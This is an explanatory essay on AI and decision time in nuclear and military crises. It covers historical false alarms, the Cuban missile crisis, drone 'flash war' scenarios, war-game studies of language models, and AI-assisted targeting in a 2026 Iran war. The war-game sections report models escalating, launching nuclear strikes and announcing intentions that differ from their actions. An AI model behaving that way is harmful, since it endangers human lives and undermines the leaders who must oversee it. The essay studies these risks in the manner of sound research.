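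Petrov telephoned his superiors to tell them that the computer's alarm was false. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, whatever the duty officer thought. In the popular version, he instead saved the world by keeping the alarm to himself. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) also describes him as choosing not to report it, and Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls this a "risky decision".

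It is also doubtful that the Soviet Union would have launched if Petrov had said nothing. Further checking was more likely, because at least three more command centres stood between him and a decision, and each could have spotted the error. Soviet forces were mostly organised to absorb an attack and then retaliate. On a satellite alarm alone, the leadership would probably have issued only a preliminary command to ready the forces, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the PIR Center, a Russian institute, also treats the story with caution, noting that it has been popular in the Western media since 1993.

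Nobody can be sure how the Soviet leaders would have behaved that month. Three weeks earlier, their air force had shot down a Korean airliner, which set off a bitter quarrel with Washington. Petrov did not know how they would behave either, and rejecting the computer's warning took courage. He could do it because he had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like and a second set of sensors to compare with the first. An officer with only the computer's warning would have had little reason to doubt it.

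### What six days of discussion changed in 1962

Unlike these false alarms, the Cuban missile crisis began with a true report, and President Kennedy had to decide how to respond to it rather than whether to believe it. On the morning of 16 October 1962, he learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Most of the advisers he gathered that day favoured an air strike, and at first he did too.

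Over the next few days, Kennedy and his advisers found problems with an air strike. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile. A strike would kill Soviet soldiers, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might respond by seizing West Berlin. Some advisers were also uneasy about a surprise attack that resembled Pearl Harbor. A naval blockade would stop further deliveries and give Khrushchev a chance to back down, and Kennedy could still order a strike if it failed. He chose the blockade on 20 October and announced it on the 22nd. On the 28th, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

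The time Kennedy had to decide depended on how soon the missiles would be ready to fire and how long the Americans could keep their discovery secret. When newspapers came close to the story, he asked them to hold it. Secrecy gave him the first six days, and the blockade gave him another six by putting off the choice between attacking the missiles and accepting them.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. He took part in the meetings, but his memoir is not a neutral record. It came out in 1969, after his death, and its editor, Ted Sorensen, later admitted concealing a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. In recordings of the meetings, Kennedy sounds more warlike in the first days than the memoir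 suggests. People who come through a crisis safely also tend to credit the way they handled it.

The recordings support his main point. President Kennedy made them secretly at the time, and they show that the group leaned towards an air strike on the first day. They can't prove that the extra days caused the change, or that a group with a 24-hour deadline would not have thought of a blockade by the evening. More time also did not persuade everyone. The military chiefs wanted to attack throughout, and pressure for a strike returned on 27 October, after Soviet forces shot down an American plane over Cuba. The advisers did not find out during the crisis that the Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons. Americans learned this only decades later, and the attack that the group first favoured now looks far more dangerous than the advisers realised.

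### Whether AI would shorten or lengthen the warning

SIPRI is mainly concerned with AI in ordinary military systems rather than in nuclear launch orders. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks. If an enemy used AI to mount a cyberattack on such a satellite during a conventional war, the US might mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike. AI could also help a country find its rival's mobile missiles and submarines. The rival might then feel pressure to fire its weapons before losing them. SIPRI expects the largest arsenals to remain hard to destroy in the near term, but smaller ones, such as Pakistan's or North Korea's, could become more vulnerable.

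AI advice could also use up thinking time. Officials may accept a recommendation because they cannot check it in time. SIPRI considers AI good at solving puzzles, such as where a missile will land, but weaker at judging what a rival intends. In one set of simulated crises, language models often escalated more than people did.

A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the US however fast anyone's computers are, which is a reason to doubt that AI will reduce nuclear decisions to seconds. Flight time changes when a country moves its missiles closer or builds a different kind of weapon, and it is already much shorter between neighbours like India and Pakistan. Faster computing can instead shorten the period before a launch, when leaders are trying to stop a conventional war or an unexplained cyberattack from turning nuclear. Kennedy had six days for a decision of this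 kind in the Cuban missile crisis, and missile flight times did not guarantee him that time.

For the same reason, AI could give a president more time only by reducing the minutes people spend on detection, assessment and briefing. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. In the earlier example, cutting assessment from six minutes to one would raise the president's thinking time from 10 minutes to 15. Against the submarine's missile, the same cut would still leave the president three minutes short.

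AI might give leaders much more time by detecting preparations for an attack days before a launch. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) lists better strategic warning among AI's benefits, and new vulnerabilities that could lead to accidental escalation among its risks. But a forecast of an attack is harder to check than a report of a launch. In 1979 and 1980, officers could check whether satellites and radars had detected any missiles, but no sensor can confirm that a rival has decided to attack. A government that believed a false forecast might take steps that its rival would read as preparations for war.

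Past false alarms also give engineers reason to be cautious about how they add AI to warning systems. In June 1980, false missiles appeared in NORAD's processed messages but not in the direct sensor feeds, and officers saw the contradiction because they had both. If an AI system merged all the sensor data into a single high-confidence assessment, officers might have nothing on the screen to reveal an error in the merging. Keeping a separate sensor feed would add little delay, but it would help only if someone still looked at it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed state to conduct new safety reviews that account for AI.

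### Taking missiles off alert

*De-alerting* means adding a physical step that makes a launch take hours or days. For example, a country might store its warheads away from its missiles. SIPRI notes that China and India typically do this in peacetime. With that delay, a false alarm that lasts half an hour cannot lead to a launch, even if everyone believes it.

The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that a crisis could set off a race to put them back on. Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to refit their warheads. If one sees the other start, it has a strong reason to start at once, because whoever finishes first could strike while the other's missiles are still unusable. Investors in China rushed to sell before a trading halt for a similar reason. Submarines on patrol weaken the incentive to race because they could still retaliate against the country that finished first. Each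 side would also want to verify that the other's missiles were off alert, which has become harder to arrange. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

An opinion piece in Warrior Maven argues that campaigners have greatly exaggerated the 1980 alarms, and points out that the alarms never led to a missile attack conference. That is good evidence that the safeguards worked in peacetime, but weaker evidence that they would handle an alarm during a war between nuclear powers, which is what worries Sagan.

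### Refusing to launch on warning alone

A government can choose not to launch until it has confirmed a nuclear explosion, and it needs no agreement with rivals or inspectors to do so. If its submarines or mobile missiles can survive a first strike, this policy gives its leaders hours or longer to decide instead of minutes. France does not have a launch-on-warning policy, according to SIPRI, while Russia and the US keep forces that they can launch within minutes.

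A leader who waits before retaliating could lose the land-based missiles. The leader might also die before giving an order, which would tempt an enemy to aim at the capital first. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to deal with that danger. If nuclear weapons had exploded and the leadership had gone silent, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. Authorising launch in advance like this may make a leader more willing to wait, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader surviving. But it also leaves the final decision to a handful of people cut off from everyone else, and relies on sensors to recognise a nuclear attack correctly.

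### Hotlines and the agreement on human control

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. In 1976 they signed a further protocol to the hotline agreement, and that protocol apparently stayed secret until 2013. Even so, Leonid Brezhnev's complaint about the November 1979 false alarm reached President Carter five days after the event, through the Soviet ambassador.

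A hotline is of limited use when screens show a mass attack, because an honest rival and a lying one would both deny it. It helps more when something has happened and it is unclear whether anyone intended it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (September 2026) reported a warning from US and Chinese experts that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposes an AI hotline and talks on how to handle AI errors. If the two governments had agreed beforehand what evidence to exchange, an innocent one could use those minutes to send that evidence along with its denial.

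In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The statement rules out handing the launch decision to a machine, but it does not specify how long a human should have to decide. A president who approved an AI's recommendation after 30 seconds would still comply with the statement.

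President Trump and President Xi went further on paper in Shenzhen in November 2026, when they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, nuclear or not, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work. A promise by both not to launch on warning alone would do more to protect a president's time to think, though each would have to trust the other to keep it.

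## War games with machine-speed forces and language models

Nobody has fought a flash war, so most of the evidence comes from war games in which people or AI models play national leaders in an invented crisis. In some of these games, AI models have readily used nuclear weapons. Those results don't show that human leaders would have too little time to stop the models, and few games have tested this.

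### How a flash war would start

Since the 1980s, some warships have had defences that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person, once the crew has switched them to automatic. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who was in charge of drafting the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, imagined this kind of fighting spreading along a whole front over several decades, with thousands of drones on each side reacting to one another. People could adjust the drones' general instructions but could not intervene in individual exchanges.

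Suppose the fleets of two countries, North and South, are a few kilometres apart. Each has authorised its software to answer any attack with 20% more drones than the attacker sent. A faulty sensor reports an attack on one of North's ships, and North's software launches 10 drones. South's software replies with 12, North's with about 14, and so on, with one reply every 30 seconds. If detection, briefing and execution take eight minutes, an admiral's order to stop takes effect after 16 replies. By then the latest wave contains

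10 × 1.2<sup>16</sup> ≈ 185 drones

Both programs have followed their instructions exactly, and the escalation resulted from those instructions as well as from speed. If each side had set its software to reply with 10% fewer drones than it faced, the 16th reply would have used about two drones, and the fight would have been nearly over before the admiral could act.

Warnings about flash wars often merge three claims that each need separate evidence: that machines escalate more than people, that machines act faster than people can intervene, and that people choose worse when hurried. In the example, the extra 20% corresponds to the first claim, the 16 replies to the second, and the admiral's order after a few seconds' thought to the third.

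The comparison with the 2010 flash crash also needs care. The study of E-mini trading records found that high-frequency trading programs traded much as usual, although the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Brown, Gould and Hamilton, calls them the main cause of the crash. Stop orders are a closer parallel to the two fleets, because one stop order can trigger the next.

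A loop could also begin before anyone fires. In *The Politics of Speed*, a United Nations University article, Tshilidzi Marwala describes a scenario in which one country's AI estimates a 70% chance of attack, so the country moves its forces into a defensive position. The rival's AI classifies this as preparation for war and recommends the same defensive move, which seems to confirm the first AI's forecast.

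An AI can shorten the time a rival has to decide just by carrying out its task efficiently. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, reports an example from the arms control scholar Stephen Herzog. The US tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventional missile from far away, but the launch fails. An AI managing the battle picks a submarine just off the Chinese coast to fire instead. The choice is efficient, but China might now have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether the missile is nuclear.

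Scharre thinks competition could push armed forces to automate even if they would rather not. He cites Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the US would respond to rivals whose machines made bad decisions but faster ones. Aster and Birch's directors had the same reason to approve mines on sight.

### RAND's game with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes a war game in which players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to allow. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation.

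Of the games discussed here, this one bears most directly on whether machines can act faster than people can intervene, but it is still weak evidence. It was a single exploratory game with no real autonomous weapons, so the result depends partly on how the designers expected such weapons to behave. The RAND team recommended testing more scenarios.

Players also changed the autonomy settings to show the other side how determined they were. Handing control to a machine can make a threat more believable because the leader can no longer hesitate, but the leader also loses time to think.

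Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, has imagined a Cuban missile crisis in which Kennedy could have programmed the blockading ships to fire automatically on any Soviet ship that crossed the line. The real blockade gave both leaders six more days to decide, but an automatic one could have started a battle as soon as one Soviet captain misjudged his position. The threat might also have failed because, as the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* explains, Moscow could have thought the Americans were bluffing about the ships being autonomous.

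### What language models did in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had AI models run eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. They tested five models, using a single model for all eight countries in each game. The games began in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. Each model played ten games from each starting point, making 150 in all. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike.

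The researchers scored each action by its severity. De-escalation scored −2, ordinary diplomacy 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A country that took one de-escalatory action and one non-violent escalatory action in a turn scored 10. In the peacetime games, the average score for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. All five models built up their armed forces, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns.

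The models with safety training rarely launched nuclear strikes. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in roughly one action in 500 in the peacetime games. A version of GPT-4 without safety training, which once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it," launched them in about one action in 14.

These games test how far models escalate, but they include no human players for comparison. Rivera and colleagues say people tend to be more cautious in similar games, which is a less direct comparison than having people play the same game. They also assumed that every action took effect immediately, and their games had no human leader who might have stepped in.

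*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) directly compared human experts with language models in a war game. The 214 national security experts played in 48 teams as advisers to the US president. In the game, Chinese militia boats surround an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended a response and set rules for a new AI weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played 80 simulated games in each configuration, with one model writing a whole team's discussion.

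GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically.

The simulated advisers were also poor substitutes for people. They hardly disagreed with one another, and a team of "pacifists" made much the same choices as a team of "aggressive sociopaths". Surprisingly, telling the human experts that the weapon was more or less accurate had no measurable effect on their decisions.

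A cautious AI adviser isn't necessarily safer. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI council and a human council each advised the US in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The human council sent tougher signals early, such as escorting ships through a Chinese blockade, and China backed down. The AI council was more measured, and China invaded. One simulated crisis can't establish a general rule, but it shows why counting aggressive moves is a crude measure of the danger of war.

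### Nuclear crises with a deadline

AI companies have long since replaced the models in those studies. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved simultaneously.

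Nine games had no deadline in the story but stopped after at most 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline before turn 40. Having a deadline made a large difference to who won, as these results from games between different models show.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

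GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and its rivals came to exploit this. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns. On the last turn, when Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, GPT-5.2 ordered a large campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". One of the random accidents built into Payne's simulation then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

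Payne's deadline was a set number of turns and did not reduce the time models had to reason about each move, so this result does not show that time pressure makes models reckless. A side that was behind on the last turn had lost for good, which gave it a reason to take bigger risks near the end. An ice hockey team that is a goal down in the final minute replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker for the same reason, even when the coach has had time to think it through.

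The games with deadlines also had different plots, such as those about a regime fighting to survive and a country afraid of a first strike. Either might provoke escalation even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the plot. A better test would run each plot with and without a deadline.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The rules partly explain this aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A human president would have reasons to avoid nuclear war that have nothing to do with territory.

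Even under these rules, the models behaved very differently. When GPT-5.2 played against itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude playing each other crossed the nuclear threshold on turn four. Claude did not choose all-out nuclear war in any game, while Gemini chose it once.

Other recent games have escalated less. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear powers with a border dispute. League and Dawson expected the escalation that Rivera and Payne had reported, but the two countries at first avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. They conclude that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from. Keating reports that other researchers have got less escalatory advice from models by changing the models' instructions.

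Whether machines escalate more than people depends on the model, its instructions and what the game rewards. In War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie add that war games are useful largely because they reveal how people with real experience think, which models playing each other can't do. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, also argues that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real crises.

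Payne's results suggest a problem for a leader who uses AI as an adviser. Officials might test a model on crises with no deadline, find it restrained and come to trust it. In a real crisis with a deadline, the same model might recommend a nuclear strike when officials have the least time to question it.

### Schneider's games at the Hoover Institution

Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both of the 2024 studies of language models, runs crisis games at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. In one game in autumn 2025, Keating, political staff and China specialists played senior Chinese military leaders in a crisis set in May 2026. American and Chinese ships were crowding the waters around Taiwan, and a naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the fleet's defences. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

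Keating's group switched the system on but required a person to give the final order to fire. Every group made the same choice and kept to it as the crisis worsened. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship anyway and killed crew members. Politicians in Washington called for revenge.

The game tested whether players would hand over the decision to fire, and they would not. That is mildly reassuring, given the claim that leaders will automate under pressure, but the players were in a conference room and no real sailors were waiting for their answer. The malfunction was scripted, so it isn't evidence that human approval fails. It does show how a single error could leave leaders with a crisis they never chose, even if they then have days to respond.

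None of these games properly tests whether people make worse decisions when hurried. Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that they would, because a commander with only minutes to respond to a report of Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan could not check it or consult existing plans, and might simply approve what the AI proposed. Robert Kennedy believed a 24-hour deadline would have had a similar effect in 1962. Researchers could test this by giving half of the teams an hour to respond to the same crisis and the other half five minutes, with and without an AI adviser. Lamparth and colleagues randomly assigned teams to conditions that differed in the weapon, its crew and China's behaviour, but not in the time allowed.

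### Why wars may stay slow

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that organisation and politics slow wars down, and that the expected arrival of machine-speed war keeps getting later. Software that finds a thousand targets in a minute still leaves people to work out which are worth attacking, whether allies will object and what the war is for. Armed forces may hold more meetings about those questions, because they now have more information to argue about.

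Distance also slows the fighting. If the fleets of North and South were 300 kilometres apart and their drones flew at 300 kilometres an hour, each wave would take an hour to arrive. An admiral who needed eight minutes for detection, briefing and execution would have 52 minutes to think. The fleets could also run out of drones. In the original example, if each fleet carried 200, both would use nearly all of them within six minutes.

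Scharre accepts much of this. He expects machine-speed war to take decades to arrive, and notes that people still control most of the drones in Ukraine remotely. Drones have also helped slow the war there. The front has hardly moved, partly because they spot any force that gathers for an attack.

These limits on speed are weaker than they seem, though. Distance slows a battle only if each side waits for the drones to arrive, and software could respond as soon as it detected a launch. Running out of drones would end the battle two minutes before the admiral could have stopped it, and both governments would be left with sunken ships and angry voters. The war that followed might be slow, but the governments would have had no time to decide whether to begin it. In cyberwarfare, as Scharre points out, distance and supply do little to slow an attack.

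In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) gives a different reason to doubt predictions of AI-driven escalation. Governments might see the danger and become more cautious, rather than adopt the technology carelessly as those predictions assume. He expects caution from nuclear powers that are confident their weapons would survive a first strike. A country without that confidence has more reason to automate, because it may lose its forces while its leaders deliberate. If AI makes missiles and submarines easier to find, as SIPRI fears for the smaller arsenals, more countries could lose that confidence.

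Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that people worried about imaginary disasters have overlooked one that nearly happened. But a near miss does not by itself refute Lindsay, because AI could help cause a crisis without moving too fast for anyone to intervene.

### Circuit breakers without an exchange

A trading halt works because an exchange can stop everyone at once, but Scharre sees no equivalent way to pause a war. Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose building a pause into the weapons. A treaty would define a measure of escalation, based on things like the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the kinds of weapons in use. If the measure rose too quickly, every AI weapon on both sides would pause or scale back its attacks. Surveillance would continue, so commanders could see what was happening while they decided what to do.

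The pause's proposers recognise that an aggressor might seize territory slowly enough to avoid triggering it. To address this, they would include subtler kinds of aggression in the measure and let defenders respond in proportion. But both sides in a war usually say they are defending themselves, so both could claim this exception and leave the pause with little effect. The proposers also accept that defenders may lose some battles because of a pause, which is a lot to ask of a country under invasion.

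A pause could also have a magnet effect, since a commander who saw it coming would have a reason to attack before it began. Enforcing a pause is even harder. Brown, Gould and Hamilton point to the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. Its inspectors can look for stockpiles and factories, but a government could change the software in its drones minutes after an inspection.

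A country can limit its own machines without a treaty. Suppose North's software may launch no more than 20 drones in a wave without human approval. In the original example, North's next wave would reach 21 drones after two minutes, so the software would have to stop and wait for approval. If South's software only replies to attacks, it would stop too, so a cap on one side would be enough to end an accidental exchange. The cap would not stop a deliberate attack, and an enemy who knew about it could send 50 drones and expect a weak reply.

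Part of the solution is to apply the cap only to counterattacks and let the software shoot down as many incoming drones as it can. The fleet could then protect itself while the admiral decided whether to strike back. Automatic defences can make fatal mistakes too, and American Patriot batteries were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. But shooting down a drone is much less likely to provoke the other side than sinking a ship.

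Existing limits on delegation mostly concern nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says that a US defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official whom Keating interviewed, says that human control means at least that a system never exceeds the authority people have given it. Both fleets' software met that standard throughout, but the combination of the two navies' limits became dangerous even though each navy's limits looked reasonable on their own.

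Rivals could therefore agree on how their machines should behave when they meet. The US and the Soviet Union did this for ships and aircraft in 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres at sea. A modern version might require autonomous boats to keep a minimum distance from foreign warships and to give a recognisable warning before firing. Both sides gain from avoiding accidents, so each has some reason to comply even though nobody can force it to. Such rules would probably fail at once in a war that one side wants.

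Direct lines between local commanders would help with accidents that happen anyway. In Payne's games, only the side that suffered an accident knew it was one, and its rival saw just an unexplained escalation. A fleet commander could call their counterpart and explain before leaders in either capital had been fully briefed. Marwala wants autonomous weapons to carry recorders like an aircraft's black box, and a navy could make its explanation easier to believe by offering to share part of the record. Reading it would take longer than 30 seconds, so both sides would need to keep their software from firing in the meantime.

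## AI-assisted targeting and intelligence in the 2026 Iran war

Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military used AI more in its 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. Unlike in the drone exchange between North and South, people still approved the strikes. Even so, American missiles hit a primary school on the first day and killed more than 150 people, and that spring a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. People could have said no in both cases, but they may have had too little time to check, or they may have had enough time and trusted the wrong information.

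### From sensor data to a strike

American officers use the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir, to find targets and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained AI to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. More than 100,000 personnel now use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Maven combines data feeds from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports on one display. The journalist Katrina Manson counts more than 179 feeds, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Image-recognition software marks objects of interest, and language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents. Maven can then suggest targets, give their coordinates, rank them by importance and help planners choose weapons. After a strike, AI tools help assess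 the damage.

Before the military strikes a suggested target, a person nominates it, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites such as buildings and bases come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of these sites, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date.

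### One target every 86 seconds

The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total averages about one target every 86 seconds.

That pace describes the whole campaign, so an officer may have spent longer on each target. If 20 teams had reviewed targets at the same time, each could have spent 29 minutes per target without slowing the campaign. Much of the work also came before the war, and the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites in that period. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers would normally look at each planned target again in the final 24 to 48 hours.

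The pace gives an idea of how much work a proper final check would have involved. If an analyst needs an hour to compare an old entry with new satellite pictures, checking 1,000 entries would take about 42 analysts working 12-hour shifts for two days. The US military could surely have found that many, but the list was far longer than 1,000 entries, and planners added hundreds more in the final weeks. One person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the volume could have overwhelmed the staff.

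Maven may have made this imbalance worse. According to Manson, it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. If the same number of people review five times as many targets, they have a fifth of the time for each one.

### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The building had once been part of the base. Satellite pictures show that by 2016 it had its own entrances and a wall separated it from the base. Google Earth images show a play area from 2017.

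On the first morning of the war, teachers were calling parents to collect their children when the missiles struck. Abdollah Karyanipak, whose two sons, aged seven and eight, died in the strike, told The Washington Post that he heard three or four explosions while he was waiting at the front door.

Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media first reported at least 175 and later 182 (168 children and 14 adults). An early report from Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, spent months identifying victims by name and reached 157, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or under, according to its page *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). That figure is probably the most reliable because others can check the names, though it would omit anyone Airwars could not identify.

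### What officials have admitted and what sources have told reporters

The US government has published no findings. The admiral in charge of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. President Trump first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, but later accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. A United Nations mission has found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

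Everything else about the cause comes from unnamed officials. In March they told reporters that a preliminary inquiry had found the US at fault. Central Command officers had set the missile's coordinates using outdated data from the DIA, according to a New York Times report summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026). A fuller investigation reached Central Command in April. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that it was still there in July. One official blamed the delay on how far back the failures went.

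Cohen's sources also said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators also found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its systems did not share information with one another.

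AI's role is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and that Pentagon investigators blamed staff cuts and overreliance on AI, along with the old data. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter strongly critical of the administration, summarises this as using AI for work that once took analysts hours. Albergotti's sources blame people. They think the base had probably been on a target list for years, and that analysts missed both the new walls and public information about the school, which could be found even by searching Iranian business listings. Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) also thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

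Most of these accounts are compatible. Analysts could have listed the site years ago and failed to update the entry, Maven could have recommended the site because of that entry, and a commander could have approved it. It is harder to establish whether someone would have checked the entry if the military had relied less on AI. The investigators reportedly complained of overreliance, which suggests someone would have, but their report is still secret.

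### Ten years to correct a record

The military had about ten years between the wall's construction and the war to correct its database. By rushing in February 2026, it lost its last chance to catch the error. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors similarly had far longer than the two days of the run to fix the bank's weaknesses.

Much of that haste was the military's own choice. The US and Israel decided when to start the war, and they had a reason to strike quickly because a fast campaign gave Iran less chance to hit back. But that reason applies mainly to targets that can move, such as missile launchers and Iranian commanders. Buildings would still be there a week later, so the military could have hit the urgent targets on the first day and left the buildings with outdated entries until analysts had rechecked them.

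The default also put the school at risk, because an old entry apparently stayed usable unless somebody objected to it. If entries had expired after a year unless an analyst renewed them, the school's would have come up for renewal about ten times after the wall appeared. Any entry that overworked staff didn't get to would have dropped off the list instead of staying on it.

Staff cuts made it less likely that anyone would object to a target. Congress created a Pentagon office in 2022 to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced it. Schwartz reports in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* that Central Command had one person assigned to this work when the war began. Reviewing all of the first day's targets in an eight-hour shift would have left that person 29 seconds for each.

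Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the military's main databases. The military has also tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before a strike. If Cohen's sources are right, the tighter procedures matter most, because the databases already contained warnings in February and commanders went ahead anyway. Commanders could also ignore Maven's new flags unless the rules forbid a strike until someone has dealt with them.

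*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would resemble a trading halt, and the US could adopt it without Iran's consent. Iran might try to exploit it by inventing casualties, but the trigger could be the military's own assessment. Here, officers had established within a week that the US was responsible, and evidence was emerging that old intelligence was partly to blame. A pause limited to targets with old entries would have let most of the campaign continue. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command shared the investigators' findings with only a handful of officers, while other commanders who could have used them kept launching strikes.

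### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN revealed a near miss from earlier in the war. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

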